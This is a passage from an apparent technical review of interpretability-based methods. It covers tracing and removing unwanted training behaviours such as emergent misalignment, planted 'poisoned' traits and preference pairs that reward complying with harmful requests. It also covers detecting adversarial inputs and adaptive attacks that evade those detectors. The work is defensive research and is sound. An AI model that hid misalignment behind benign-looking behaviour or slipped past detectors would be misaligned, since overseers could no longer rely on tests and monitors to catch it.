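Such low rates can be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, hid emergent misalignment on general test questions. The models still gave harmful answers to prompts that resembled the original training data. Epifano did not test for this and acknowledges that it could affect the results for both deletion and correction.

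### Ignoring individual words

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, kept every training example but stopped the model from learning certain parts of the answers. Their method scores each token, which is a word or part of a word, by how much more likely it became through fine-tuning:

score of token i = log p_after(y_i) − log p_before(y_i)

For example, if fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 2% to 20%, its score is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The scores come from a model already fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh, smaller model on the same text, excluding the 40% of tokens with the highest scores from the loss. The new model still read those tokens but was not trained to produce them.

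| Misaligned answers | All tokens | Random 40% ignored | Top 40% ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |

Few of the high-scoring tokens were medical terms. Many, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", expressed unjustified certainty, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding about overconfident advice. In Qwen, however, this pattern largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for how unexpected each token was.

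The comparison with random tokens is not entirely fair, because high-scoring tokens also tend to be the hardest for the original model to predict. Ignoring them removes more of the training signal than ignoring the same number of random tokens, so part of the drop may come from the model learning less. The model became much worse at predicting the bad medical answers, although most of that change was in the targeted words. Masud and Parvez trained each model only once per condition, and the models are very small by current standards.

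### When filtering does no better than chance

Emergent misalignment comes from a distinct and recognisable set of examples, but many of the habits a model shows after ordinary fine-tuning may not. Epifano summarises a 2026 experiment in which researchers used several attribution methods to rank OLMo 3's fine-tuning data by its estimated contribution to seven behaviours. They removed the top 10% or 25% for each behaviour and retrained the model. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing random examples. The same methods did reduce emergent misalignment when the researchers mixed risky financial advice with ordinary chat, so the methods can work.

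The researchers argue that fine-tuning brings out these behaviours instead of teaching them. OLMo 3 had already seen many assistant-style answers in an earlier stage of training, so almost any fine-tuning data may be enough to make it act like an assistant. In support of this, fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced many of the same behaviours, and removing all bold formatting from the fine-tuning data did not stop the model from using bold.

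Refusing requests was the only behaviour that filtering reduced. OLMo 2's harmful compliance was also a change in when the model refuses, so the two results are compatible. Refusal may depend on a limited set of examples that a developer can find and change, while a habit such as telling users their feelings are valid may not.

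## Predicting from a dataset what a language model will learn

Most of the methods in the previous section start from a trained model and a behaviour that someone has noticed. Developers would rather find the problem before paying for the training run. If they can read the original model's activations as concepts, they can pass the dataset through that model before training. Training is likely to strengthen concepts that are stronger in the training answers than in the model's own answers, or stronger in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

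### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies this idea to character traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). A persona vector is a concept direction for one trait, and making one requires only the trait's name and a short description:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user and to be frank.
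2. The model under study answers a set of questions under both instructions.
3. Another language model scores the answers for the trait, and the researchers discard those that don't match their instruction.
4. The vector is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the last step a difference in means. This calculation is the same as Dreyer and colleagues' signal-CAV, up to a constant factor. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with five pairs of instructions and 240 questions, producing 2,400 answers per trait.

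Anthropic tested the vectors by adding them to the activations of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while they were answering. Adding the "evil" vector made the models write about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent facts. This shows that the vectors affect behaviour rather than just correlate with it.

Anthropic predicted a dataset's effect from the projection difference between the training answers and the model's own answers. The team built a range of datasets that instil unwanted traits, some of them unexpectedly. For example, training on wrong answers to school maths problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to inventing facts. The projection difference, calculated before training, predicted well which dataset would produce which trait. However, the team designed these datasets to change the model's character, so they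 probably differed more from one another than ordinary datasets do.

A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. For each trait, Anthropic trained models on the conversations with the highest projection difference, on those with the lowest, and on a random selection. The high-scoring conversations strengthened the trait compared with the random ones, and the low-scoring ones usually weakened it.

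The same pattern appeared after a language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait, so the vectors detected something this filter missed. For instance, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy. Conversations in which the model answered a vague question without asking what the user meant made hallucination more likely. A reviewer looking for flattery or false statements could easily miss both kinds of conversation.

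These comparisons involve the two ends of a ranking, so they provide little evidence about how reliable the score is for a single conversation in the middle. Like TCAV, the method requires someone to name the trait first.

### Describing what people prefer

Preference datasets offer a way around this, because each pair already contains a comparison. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for everything that regularly distinguishes the two answers, then check which of these differences predict people's choices. Their method, WIMHF, works as follows:

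1. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 32 features, and about four are active for each pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of some property and negative if the second does.
3. Show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask what distinguishes the answers. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The description survives only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature.
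4. Estimate how each feature affects the choice, allowing for length, because people often prefer longer answers.

The last step is a logistic regression:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here *z* is the feature's value, measured in standard deviations, and ℓ is the difference in length. If α is zero, β is 0.5 and the answers are equally long, a pair with *z* = 1 has odds of e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, in favour of the first answer. This is a probability of 62%.

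Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The third column of the table shows how much more or less often an answer wins when it has the property.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change, in points | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena (votes by users of a public website) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
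| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF (for training a helpful, harmless assistant) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The first and third rows conflict, and the many developers who mix such datasets train on both. From the last row, a model could learn a shortcut and avoid environmental topics even where they matter. Annotators seem to have rejected environmental advice because it was irrelevant. In the examples, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting clothes for the sake of the planet. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre.

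The 32 features account for much, but not all, of what can be predicted. Their average AUC for predicting choices across the datasets was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly. The team did not use the reward model to train a chat model, so the effect on answers to users is unknown.

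### From preference pairs to predicted behaviour

WIMHF's embeddings come from a separate model, so its features describe the data but may not match the concepts of the model that will learn from it. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the activations of the model they are about to train. They also train it and check what changed. The work comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers. Its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, invites readers to sign up for early access.

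The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the open data behind the OLMo 3 models. The team first fine-tuned the model on Dolci's example answers. Before applying DPO to its roughly 260,000 preference pairs, they analysed the pairs:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features over both answers in every pair, and record how often each feature is active.
2. Combine features that tend to be active together. A single feature is often much narrower than a behaviour, so the analysis uses 814 clusters of features.
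3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to the features in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred.
4. Score each pair on each cluster. A feature counts +1 if it is active in more than 1% of the preferred answer but not of the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score is the average over the cluster.
5. For each topic and cluster, subtract the average score of all other pairs from the average score within the topic.
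6. Have a language model name the topics and clusters, and let a person read the pairs behind the largest differences.

For example, suppose a cluster has ten features connected with refusing. In one pair, seven are active only in the rejected answer and three are active in both, so the score is −0.7. If a topic's 400 pairs average −0.4 and all other pairs average zero, the difference Δ is −0.4. The hypothesis is then that, on this topic, the model will learn not to refuse. The test statistic is:

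z = Δ / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

*s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of pairs, each calculated separately inside and outside the topic. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and there are about 246,000 pairs outside the topic, *z* is about −16, much larger in magnitude than chance would produce.

The third step ignores the labels because sorting pairs by the difference between preferred and rejected answers would guarantee that each topic showed such a difference. Subtracting the other pairs' average is also important because preferred answers tend to be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

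The 814 clusters and 512 topics form about 417,000 combinations, and some will look striking by chance. The team keeps a combination only if the difference has the same sign in both halves of the data. This filter is weak because a combination with no real effect passes half the time. By default, the team also ranks the remaining combinations by the smaller of their two differences, which is more useful.

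This analysis finds behaviours that appear in much of the data. Another version starts with features of the prompt and compares the preferred and rejected answers to prompts of that kind. It can find behaviours limited to a narrow subject, often one that makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

### What R² = 0.9 refers to

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and had it answer prompts from Dolci before and after training. For each feature cluster, they compared the difference between preferred and rejected answers in the data with the change in the model's answers. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.9 for the analysis of the whole dataset and 0.58 for the one based on kinds of prompt.

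The higher figure, an R² of 0.9, is impressive but comes from a narrow test. DPO makes preferred answers more likely, so features that are common in them ought to become more common in the model's answers. The prompts also came from the training data, and the same autoencoder measured both the prediction and the outcome. The result does show that the ranking of clusters is a sensible guide to what to test. It doesn't show that the method foresees 90% of the changes a user would notice, or that a developer could work out in advance how far a safety score will fall.

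### Four ways to stop a model learning a behaviour

Once a developer has found an unwanted behaviour in the data, the repair has to keep the rest of what the data offers. Bhalla and colleagues derive four repairs from the equation behind DPO, rearranged to give the best possible model π for a reward *r*:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the reward is the sum of a wanted and an unwanted part, the exponential splits into two factors. Suppose the unwanted factor makes answers that mention goblins three times as likely. If another influence already makes them three times as likely during training, the model's weights don't need to change to fit this increase in the data. Removing that influence after training should also remove the extra mentions of goblins.

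An added instruction can do this. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for goblins, and the developer removes the request before deploying the model. Steering does the same by adding the goblin direction to the activations during training. Anthropic had used steering this way with persona vectors and compared it to a vaccine. Steering during training largely prevented the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test, whereas subtracting the vector after training made the model less capable.

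Filtering deletes the pairs, or only the words, that carry the behaviour. Reward shaping changes the loss instead:

−log σ(β·d + λ(s_w − s_l))

Here *d* is the usual DPO comparison of the two answers, and *s_w* and *s_l* measure how strongly the preferred and rejected answers show the behaviour. A positive λ discourages the behaviour and a negative one encourages it. At the start of training *d* is zero, so without shaping every pair has a weight of 0.5 in the update. If the behaviour is refusing, λ is −2, and *s_w* and *s_l* differ by one, a pair that prefers compliance to refusal has a weight of 0.12, while one that prefers refusal has a weight of 0.88.

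The team tested all four repairs on traits they had planted. GPT-4.1-mini wrote new answers for about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer showed the trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The researchers also had to plant the trait in about 5% of the earlier example answers, because preference training alone did not instil it without harming the model's other abilities. The poisoned model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions.

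All four repairs reduced the planted traits substantially. Deleting individual words worked less well for traits such as formality, which don't depend on any particular word. However, the team made the directions for these repairs from separate examples of the trait they had planted. Goodfire's announcement says the test shows that the pipeline can both find and remove a known fault, but the experiment in *Anatomy of Post-Training* tests only removal. Planting traits without telling the analysts what they were would have been a better test of discovery.

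### Lost safeguards in Dolci

The most serious finding in real data was that Dolci contains pairs in which the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one declines. According to Goodfire, many of these pairs use a fictional setting as an excuse, such as a world without ethics in which the model plays a rogue AI. Goodfire had some reason to expect this, because it had already traced a similar loss of refusals in OLMo 2 to that model's preference data.

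The researchers trained four models, three on Dolci and the largest on the similar Tulu 3 data. Each cell shows, in per cent, the rate of harmful responses on safety tests, the share of harmless requests answered, and the average accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 15.7 / 88.8 / 40.4 | 12.0 / 89.6 / 54.1 | 9.0 / 90.0 / 58.8 | 7.4 / 88.4 / 50.7 |
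| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 98.8 / 43.4 | 13.2 / 98.0 / 62.9 | 14.3 / 100 / 69.8 | 19.7 / 97.6 / 62.3 |
| Filtering (5% of pairs) | 15.6 / 96.0 / 42.9 | 5.8 / 93.2 / 63.3 | 5.1 / 97.6 / 68.8 | 5.0 / 94.0 / 62.2 |
| Steering | 5.9 / 82.0 / 42.8 | 9.4 / 91.6 / 62.7 | 11.6 / 99.6 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 98.4 / 62.9 |
| Reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 / 42.5 | 1.4 / 80.4 / 64.0 | 3.4 / 96.4 / 68.9 | 0.3 / 85.6 / 63.1 |

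Ordinary DPO made every model more accurate and more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. All the repairs kept accuracy within about one point of ordinary DPO's, so the gain in accuracy didn't depend on the loss of safeguards.

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which had the lowest rate of harmful responses in all four models. But it also made OLMo 3 7B refuse almost a fifth of harmless requests, compared with 2% after ordinary DPO. Filtering led to fewer of these refusals. On the two OLMo models and Tulu, where filtering helped most, it cut harmful responses by more than half, and the models still answered at least 93% of harmless requests. For the two smallest models, the table shows the best of several settings for each repair, which makes all the repairs look somewhat better than they are.

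The table omits inoculation prompting because the team couldn't get consistent improvements from it. The team's first attempt at steering pushed the preferred answers away from refusal, to make the model compensate by refusing more, but this weakened the refusal direction. Steering the rejected answers towards refusal worked better, reducing harmful responses in the 70-billion-parameter model to 8.8% instead of 17.9%.

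The team used the sparse autoencoder only to identify the problem. They chose and weighted the pairs using an ordinary concept direction for refusal, computed from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A developer who already suspected the problem could have made the same repair without the autoencoder.

### Behaviours that the repairs barely changed

Analysing the data by kind of prompt revealed stranger patterns. When people asked for resources on sensitive subjects, preferred answers often contained links, and after DPO the model produced many more links, most of them invented. It also learned to praise people who asked nonsensical physics questions and to recognise well-known benchmarks from their descriptions. One topic consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish, where the preferred answers contained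 the scene and the rejected ones were refusals.

These examples are the best evidence that the method can expose something nobody suspected. Goodfire's general tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change after DPO, so they would have missed the flattery about physics, and few developers would think to test for the fish.

Removing the behaviours was much harder. The table shows the best result from any repair, using 100 prompts for each behaviour.

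| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best repair | Share of increase undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Benchmarks recognised | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Typical elements of the fan fiction (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The team achieved it by deleting 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained links, nearly 4% of the data, but the model still invented almost ten times as many links as before DPO. This retraining check suggests that those pairs were not the main cause of the increase. The prediction that links would increase was right, but tracing the increase to particular examples was much less successful.

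The researchers think the behaviours are associated with others that the data also reward. A model that learns to look thorough may add links even if it never sees a preferred answer with a link. The fan fiction also has a simpler explanation, since the researchers later found many more such stories in the data used before DPO.

An experiment on formatting supports the idea that behaviours are entangled. The team tried to stop the model overusing bold type, emoji, horizontal rules, tables or dashes, targeting one at a time. Repairs aimed at one usually reduced the others too, which contradicts the assumption that the reward is a sum of independent parts. Repairs based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less.

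Reward shaping worked better when the data contained many clear examples. Using it on about 6,400 pairs of creative writing to encourage a poetic style raised the model's rating on a creative-writing test by 40 Elo points over the ordinary DPO model, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons between the two. Accuracy on the 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks hardly changed.

### Asking a language model to read the data

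A developer could also have a language model read the pairs instead of using activations. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles that would explain people's choices. They took the ten main features from each method for each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from WIMHF, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When the same regression included both sets, 34 features from WIMHF and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI were significant.

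The language model's principles were broader, such as creativity and clarity, and missed the preference against refusals in LMArena. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, they did better than WIMHF's features in the joint regression: eight principles were significant, compared with four features. Movva and colleagues also mention another prompting method that did find the unsafe preferences in LMArena, so the failure was due to how the language model was prompted and not to a limitation of language models in general.

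*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* labels each text with the features that are active when a language model processes it. Compared with having language models describe how datasets differ, this method found larger differences, cost between an eighth and half as much, and identified biases more reliably. It also found phrases in Tulu 3's training data that had come to trigger particular behaviour in the model.

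Goodfire argues that activations allow a direct measurement of what a model will learn from a dataset, while a language model reading the dataset has to guess, but it offers no head-to-head test. Anthropic's conversation data support the claim, since persona vectors found influential examples even after a language model had filtered the data. Epifano's medical data are evidence against it, since a language model chose which answers to correct better than attribution did. The results may differ because bad medical advice is visible in the text, whereas answering a vague question too readily looks harmless. Methods based on activations also rely on a language model to name what they find, so a good discovery can still be missed if it is poorly described.

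## Detecting adversarially perturbed inputs from their attributions

The faults in the previous sections came from the training data. An adversarial example can mislead even a model trained on good data, so the developer has to check each input for tampering as it arrives. Several teams have tried to do this using attributions, hoping that an altered image produces an unusual heatmap even when the image looks normal.

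### Why an invisible change can alter the attributions

The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), so 0 is mid-grey. The model multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog" and a negative one means "cat".

In one image, 100 white pixels show a dog, and each has a weight of 0.1. The other 9,900 pixels are mid-grey background. Half of their weights have a size of 0.05 and half 0.15, with mixed signs. For a linear model with mid-grey as the reference, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients both give each pixel an attribution equal to its weight times its value. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, or 1% of the range, in whichever direction lowers the score.

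| | Original | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution of each dog pixel | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Attribution of each background pixel | 0 | −0.0005 or −0.0015 |
| Total for the dog | 5 | 4.9 |
| Total for the background | 0 | −9.9 |
| Score | 5 (dog) | −5 (cat) |
| Interquartile range of the attributions | 0 | 0.001 |

Each shift is only 0.01, but all 10,000 lower the score. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1,000, so the score falls by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The attributions add up to the score, so their total also falls by 10, and nearly all of that change is in the background's attributions.

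People may not be able to recognise the change in attributions, because real backgrounds have texture and therefore attributions of their own, and the developer has no original image for comparison. However, a neural network's gradients also change from one input to the next, so its attributions can shift even more than a linear model's.

### ML-LOO: measuring the spread

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that attributions are usually more spread out for adversarial images than for natural ones. Their basic detector works as follows:

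1. Set one colour value of one pixel to zero and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Repeat this for every value in the image.
2. Compute the interquartile range of these scores, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
3. Flag the image if the range exceeds a threshold, chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms on natural images.

The basic detector does badly when an attack makes the model very confident in the wrong class. Yang and colleagues found that the middle layers still show signs of uncertainty in these cases, so the full method also measures the spread for neurons in those layers. It combines the results using a logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals.

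The tests of ML-LOO used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table shows the share of adversarial images that ML-LOO detected when the classifier was a ResNet. FGSM and PGD limit the change to any single pixel, JSMA limits the number of pixels changed, and the other three attacks limit the overall distance from the original image.

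| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1% false alarms | CIFAR-10, 5% | CIFAR-100, 5% | CIFAR-10, 5%, trained only on C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner (C&W) | 86% | 98% | 70% | 98% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 96% | 74% | 96% |
| Boundary | 92% | 99% | 78% | 97% |
| JSMA | 46% | 82% | 70% | 91% |
| PGD | 96% | 98% | 99% | 48% |
| FGSM | 82% | 99% | 99% | 14% |

The excellent CIFAR-10 results in the middle columns come from testing the detector on the same attack it was trained on. Yang and colleagues conclude from the last column that a detector trained on C&W can also detect unknown attacks. That holds for three of them, but the detector caught only one in seven FGSM images.

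Attacks of varying confidence were also hard to detect. With C&W examples of mixed confidence in both training and testing, ML-LOO detected 42% at a 5% false alarm rate, while three earlier detectors caught between 6% and 17%. For a second CIFAR-100 network, the published table has identical figures for two different sets of three attacks, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

Leave-one-out is also slow. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so explaining it takes 3,072 extra runs of the network. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, takes about 150,000. Yang and colleagues suggest testing only a random sample of pixels.

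### SHAP signatures: learning the pattern

Reducing a heatmap to its spread discards most of the information in it. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, kept the individual scores and trained a classifier on them. They computed the scores with SHAP, which is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A neuron's score is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the neurons could be included.

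For example, suppose an output is 4 with only neuron A, 1 with only neuron B, 9 with both and 0 with neither. A contributes 4 if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 6. B contributes 1 or 5, so its score is 3, and the two scores add up to 9.

The detector takes three steps:

1. Compute SHAP scores for the neurons in the layer just before the output. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 of these neurons and ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers.
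2. Do this for a large collection of natural images and adversarial images from many attacks. The CIFAR-10 training set had about 19,500 natural and 10,100 adversarial images.
3. Train a small neural network to tell the two kinds of signature apart.

When Fidel and colleagues altered a picture of a car so that the classifier classified it as a cat, the signature contained parts of both the usual car pattern and the usual cat pattern. They speculate that the attack had changed only fragile features and left sturdier ones in place.

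The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The team also left one combination of attack and distance measure at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on it. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973. But the training data could still contain the same attack with another distance measure, so this is a weaker test of unknown attacks than leaving out the attack entirely. Fidel and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to their detector, leaving that for future work.

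### PASA: adding noise

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, wanted a detector that doesn't train on adversarial examples. It compares each input with a noisy copy of itself:

1. Add random noise to the input *x* to get *x′*.
2. Measure how far the class scores *Z* move: δ₁ = Σ |Z(x′) − Z(x)|.
3. Measure how far the Integrated Gradients attributions *A* move: δ₂ = Σ |A(x′) − A(x)|.
4. Compare both numbers with thresholds computed from 5,000 natural images, and reject the input if either is abnormal. (Another passage in the paper accepts an input if either number is normal, which would reject fewer.)

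Which response to noise is abnormal depends on the dataset. On MNIST, noise affected adversarial images more than natural ones, but on CIFAR and ImageNet it affected them less. Bhusal and colleagues think adversarial versions of complex photographs lie far from anything in the training data, where a little more noise makes hardly any difference.

PASA would detect nothing in the linear example, because noise η changes a linear score by *w* · η and each attribution by *w_i*η_i, whatever the image is. The method works only because a neural network responds to noise more strongly around some inputs than around others.

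The thresholds come from natural images, but adversarial examples influenced the design because the team tried several noise levels on each dataset and kept the one that best separated natural from adversarial images. The table shows the share of attacks detected with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. The fractions give the largest change to any pixel, out of 255 brightness levels.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | ImageNet (ResNet) |
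| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C&W | 3.4% | 97.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 97.0% | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| BIM, 8/255 | 8.2% | 10.9% | 16.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 100% | 25.2% | 99.1% |
| PGD, 64/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PASA's performance varied widely with the attack. On CIFAR-10, it caught 25% of PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, 61% at 16/255, 95% at 32/255 and all of them at 64/255. A person could probably see a change of 64/255, which is a quarter of the whole range, while the smaller changes that PASA missed most often are also the hardest for people to notice. Against a version of PGD that limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, PASA's AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.59.

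PASA is much faster than full leave-one-out, taking about 0.016 seconds per image. It also beat a simplified ML-LOO on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with an average AUC of 0.93 against 0.61. However, the simplified version used only the output layer and replaced leave-one-out with Integrated Gradients, so this result is weak evidence of how PASA compares with the full method.

### Attackers who know about the detector

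Nearly all of these figures come from attacks that try to fool only the classifier, but an attacker who wants a false input accepted has good reason to fool the detector too. *GraphRectify* (2026), like other papers in this literature, warns that attacks designed to evade a detector can often bypass it, even if it looks reliable against attacks that ignore it.

The best-known dispute concerns AmI, a detector for face recognition systems. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network should recognise a face from features people can point to, such as the nose. They put different noses on one face and recorded which neurons changed, then put one nose on different faces and recorded which neurons stayed the same. They classed neurons that met both conditions as nose neurons. AmI compares the original network with a copy that strengthens the neurons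 linked to such features and weakens all others, and flags an image if their predictions differ. Tao and colleagues reported that it caught 94% of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary images.

Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. The reported detection rate was 0%, lower than AmI's false-alarm rate, although the attack did not take the detector into account. Carlini also criticised the original paper for not stating its assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do.

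Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objected that the 0% figure covers only images on which both copies gave the same wrong answer, and AmI misses such images by definition. They are right about what the figure measures, but anyone relying on the detector needs to know whether an attacker can produce such images, and Carlini did so every time.

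*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), a later version of the re-test, further weakened the case for AmI. With the default settings, AmI caught between 19% and 66% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, where Tao and colleagues had reported 85% to 98%. Ma and Ye could match the reported rates only by tuning one setting separately for each attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack is coming. The results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

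With another value of that setting, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the original network. Ma and Ye present this as a 100% detection rate, but their table shows that AmI also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the original network had classified correctly. A detector that flagged every image would also have a 100% detection rate, so Carlini's conclusion stands.

ML-LOO and PASA were at least tested against attackers who knew how they worked. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that such an attack fooled both the classifier and ML-LOO on 36% of images, and needed changes more than three times as large as usual. The attack succeeded on 93% of images against a simpler version of ML-LOO that used only the output layer. Under an attack of this kind, PASA's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69, and the classifier was still fooled every time. Preparing each image took the attacker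 about 28 seconds instead of less than a tenth of a second, which would do little to deter an attack.

Both teams describe their detectors as competitive under these conditions. Such figures are upper bounds on security, because a better attack might succeed more often.

Attackers can also target the attributions themselves. Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, which found that small perturbations of an input can change gradient-based attributions. An attacker can also try to fool the classifier while keeping the heatmap close to normal. According to Bhusal and colleagues, Integrated Gradients resists this better than plain gradients. In their own test, the attacked heatmaps overlapped with the originals by only 43%. Even so, whether a heatmap looks odd or normal doesn't prove whether someone has altered the image.

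### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

ML-LOO, SHAP signatures and PASA are now mainly of historical interest, but a few newer detectors still use attributions. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, a 2025 study of network traffic, uses a method closely related to SHAP signatures and tests it on three standard attacks. By contrast, *FeatureLens* (2025) detects perturbed inputs from image statistics and uses SHAP only to help people understand the detector.

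Sparse autoencoders offer another route from explanation to detection. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for ordinary images.
2. Run clean and adversarial images through it, and select the 256 features whose strength and extent increase most on the adversarial ones.
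3. For a new image, count how many of these features are active on average in each part of the image.
4. Flag the image if the count is higher than for 98% of clean images.

The selected features also worked well on new kinds of images. When the researchers selected them on everyday photographs and tested them on medical images, or the reverse, a version of the detector that combined several layers mostly kept both precision (the share of flagged images that were adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial images flagged) above 90%. The precision of a similar detector that used the raw activations fell to about 70%.

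Unseen attacks were harder to detect. Features from the layer that connects vision to language became much less useful, while those from an early vision layer remained useful. The threshold was also set using only 100 clean images, so two or three of them determine the 2% cut-off. The three attacks in the experiments were designed to fool the vision-language model, not SAEgis.

Other recent work does more to address the central objection. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, includes tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which the attacker has full access to it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains on PGD examples and tests on four other kinds of attack, as well as on attacks adapted to the detector. *NeuroTrace* (2026) is worded more carefully than earlier papers. It trains one detector on several attacks but does not call it "attack-agnostic",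 because the training data included examples of all of them.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) tested each detector on three image datasets with an attack tailored to that detector's score. Its new verifier had a higher AUC than the best older detector on every dataset and missed far fewer attacks. But a variant without the "signatures" in the paper's subtitle had a higher AUC than the full verifier under matched attacks, so the signatures don't explain the improvement.

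These detectors were tested on different datasets, attacks and measures, so the published scores can't be used to rank them against PASA or ML-LOO. The clearest progress is in how researchers test these detectors.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) avoids the race between attacks and detectors by proving a guarantee. It explains classifiers that take a vote among predictions based on random subsets of the input's features. If an attacker may change at most *T* features, the guarantee is the largest number *r* such that, for every successful attack:

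|changed features ∩ top *e* features in the explanation| ≥ r

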